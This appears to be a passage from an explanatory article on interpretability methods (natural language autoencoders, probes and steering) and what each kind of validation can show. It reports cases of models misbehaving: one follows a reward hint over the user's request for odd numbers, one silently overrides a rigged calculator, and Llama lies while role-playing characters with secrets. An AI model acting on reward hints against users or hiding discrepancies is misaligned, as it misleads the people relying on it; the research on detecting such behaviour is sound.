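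A good reconstruction doesn't imply that the description is true. The second model, which reconstructs the activation from the description, is a copy of the first layers of the network under study with a small addition at the end. If the description repeated the input text, this copy could produce a similar activation by processing that text again. The words in the description also don't need their ordinary meanings, as long as the two models use them consistently.

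A 2026 experiment, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, tested this with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Before the main training, both halves of such a system learn from descriptions written by Claude, and the experimenters asked Claude to write false ones. The resulting system recovered 68% of the variance, compared with 70% for a normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims about the text were implausible. Even in the normal system, only 7.6% of claims were plausible, down from 21% before the main training. Both systems probably recovered this much partly because they usually quoted the last token correctly, which alone allows a fairly good reconstruction. The larger system that Anthropic built for Claude Opus 4.6 was more accurate, but the text supported only 64% of its claims about themes and 24% of those about details.

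Interventions support the descriptions better than reconstruction does. When Opus 4.6 was partway through a rhyming couplet, the description mentioned a plan to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rewrote the description around a mouse, converted both versions into activations and added the difference to the model's state. The ending changed as intended about half the time. In another test, the model had seen a hint that even numbers would earn a reward, and it gave even numbers although the user had asked for odd ones. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made odd answers more common. The second test is stronger evidence because the edit didn't mention the kind of answer it was meant to produce.

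### What each purpose requires

A held-out test is enough for **prediction on familiar inputs**, provided it includes many negative examples and uses the same threshold the probe will use in practice. If 3,000 independent harmless examples produce no false alarms, we can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below 0.1%. The test doesn't need to rule out correlates, because a correlate that holds in every case the probe will be used on is as useful as the property itself.

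**Prediction on new inputs** requires the relation between the network's state and the property to hold for those inputs too. Researchers can test this by leaving whole categories out of training and by breaking the correlations they know about, as Al Zami and colleagues did with identical replies. They also have to repeat the tests when the network changes. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, for example, probes transferred between flattery and other kinds of untruth much better in base models than in the chat models made from them. Knowing the mechanism would help most here because it could indicate in advance which changes will break the probe, including changes that nobody thought to test.

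If the purpose is **control**, accuracy is the wrong measure. Al Zami and colleagues compared two directions that detected a separate set of Llama's lies almost equally well, with AUROCs of 0.977 and 0.971. They added each direction to the model's state while it played characters with something to hide. The first direction, derived from role-play, lowered the rate at which the model disclosed the hidden fact from 48% to 20%. With the second, from a trained probe, the rate fell by 9 points, which could be chance. The test had only 27 scenarios, and the first direction may have worked by changing the model's manner of speaking, but the result still shows that a direction meant for steering needs to be tested for steering.

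A probe can also control behaviour without any such effect if its output triggers a block on the answer. The probe is then part of the system that produces the behaviour, like a reservoir's readout, so the relevant test is how well the whole system performs.

An **explanation of mechanism** needs more than any of these. *Representation in large language models* requires a state that plays a causal role in behaviour, and robust behaviour, which would persist under small changes in circumstances, including changes that never occur. A readout can suggest where to look for such a state. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a sum whose answer was 491 and a calculator rigged to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. Descriptions of its activations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the calculator and then relied on its own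 result. The researchers checked this by estimating the causal effects of individual features on the output. Both numbers contributed, but the model's own answer had more influence.
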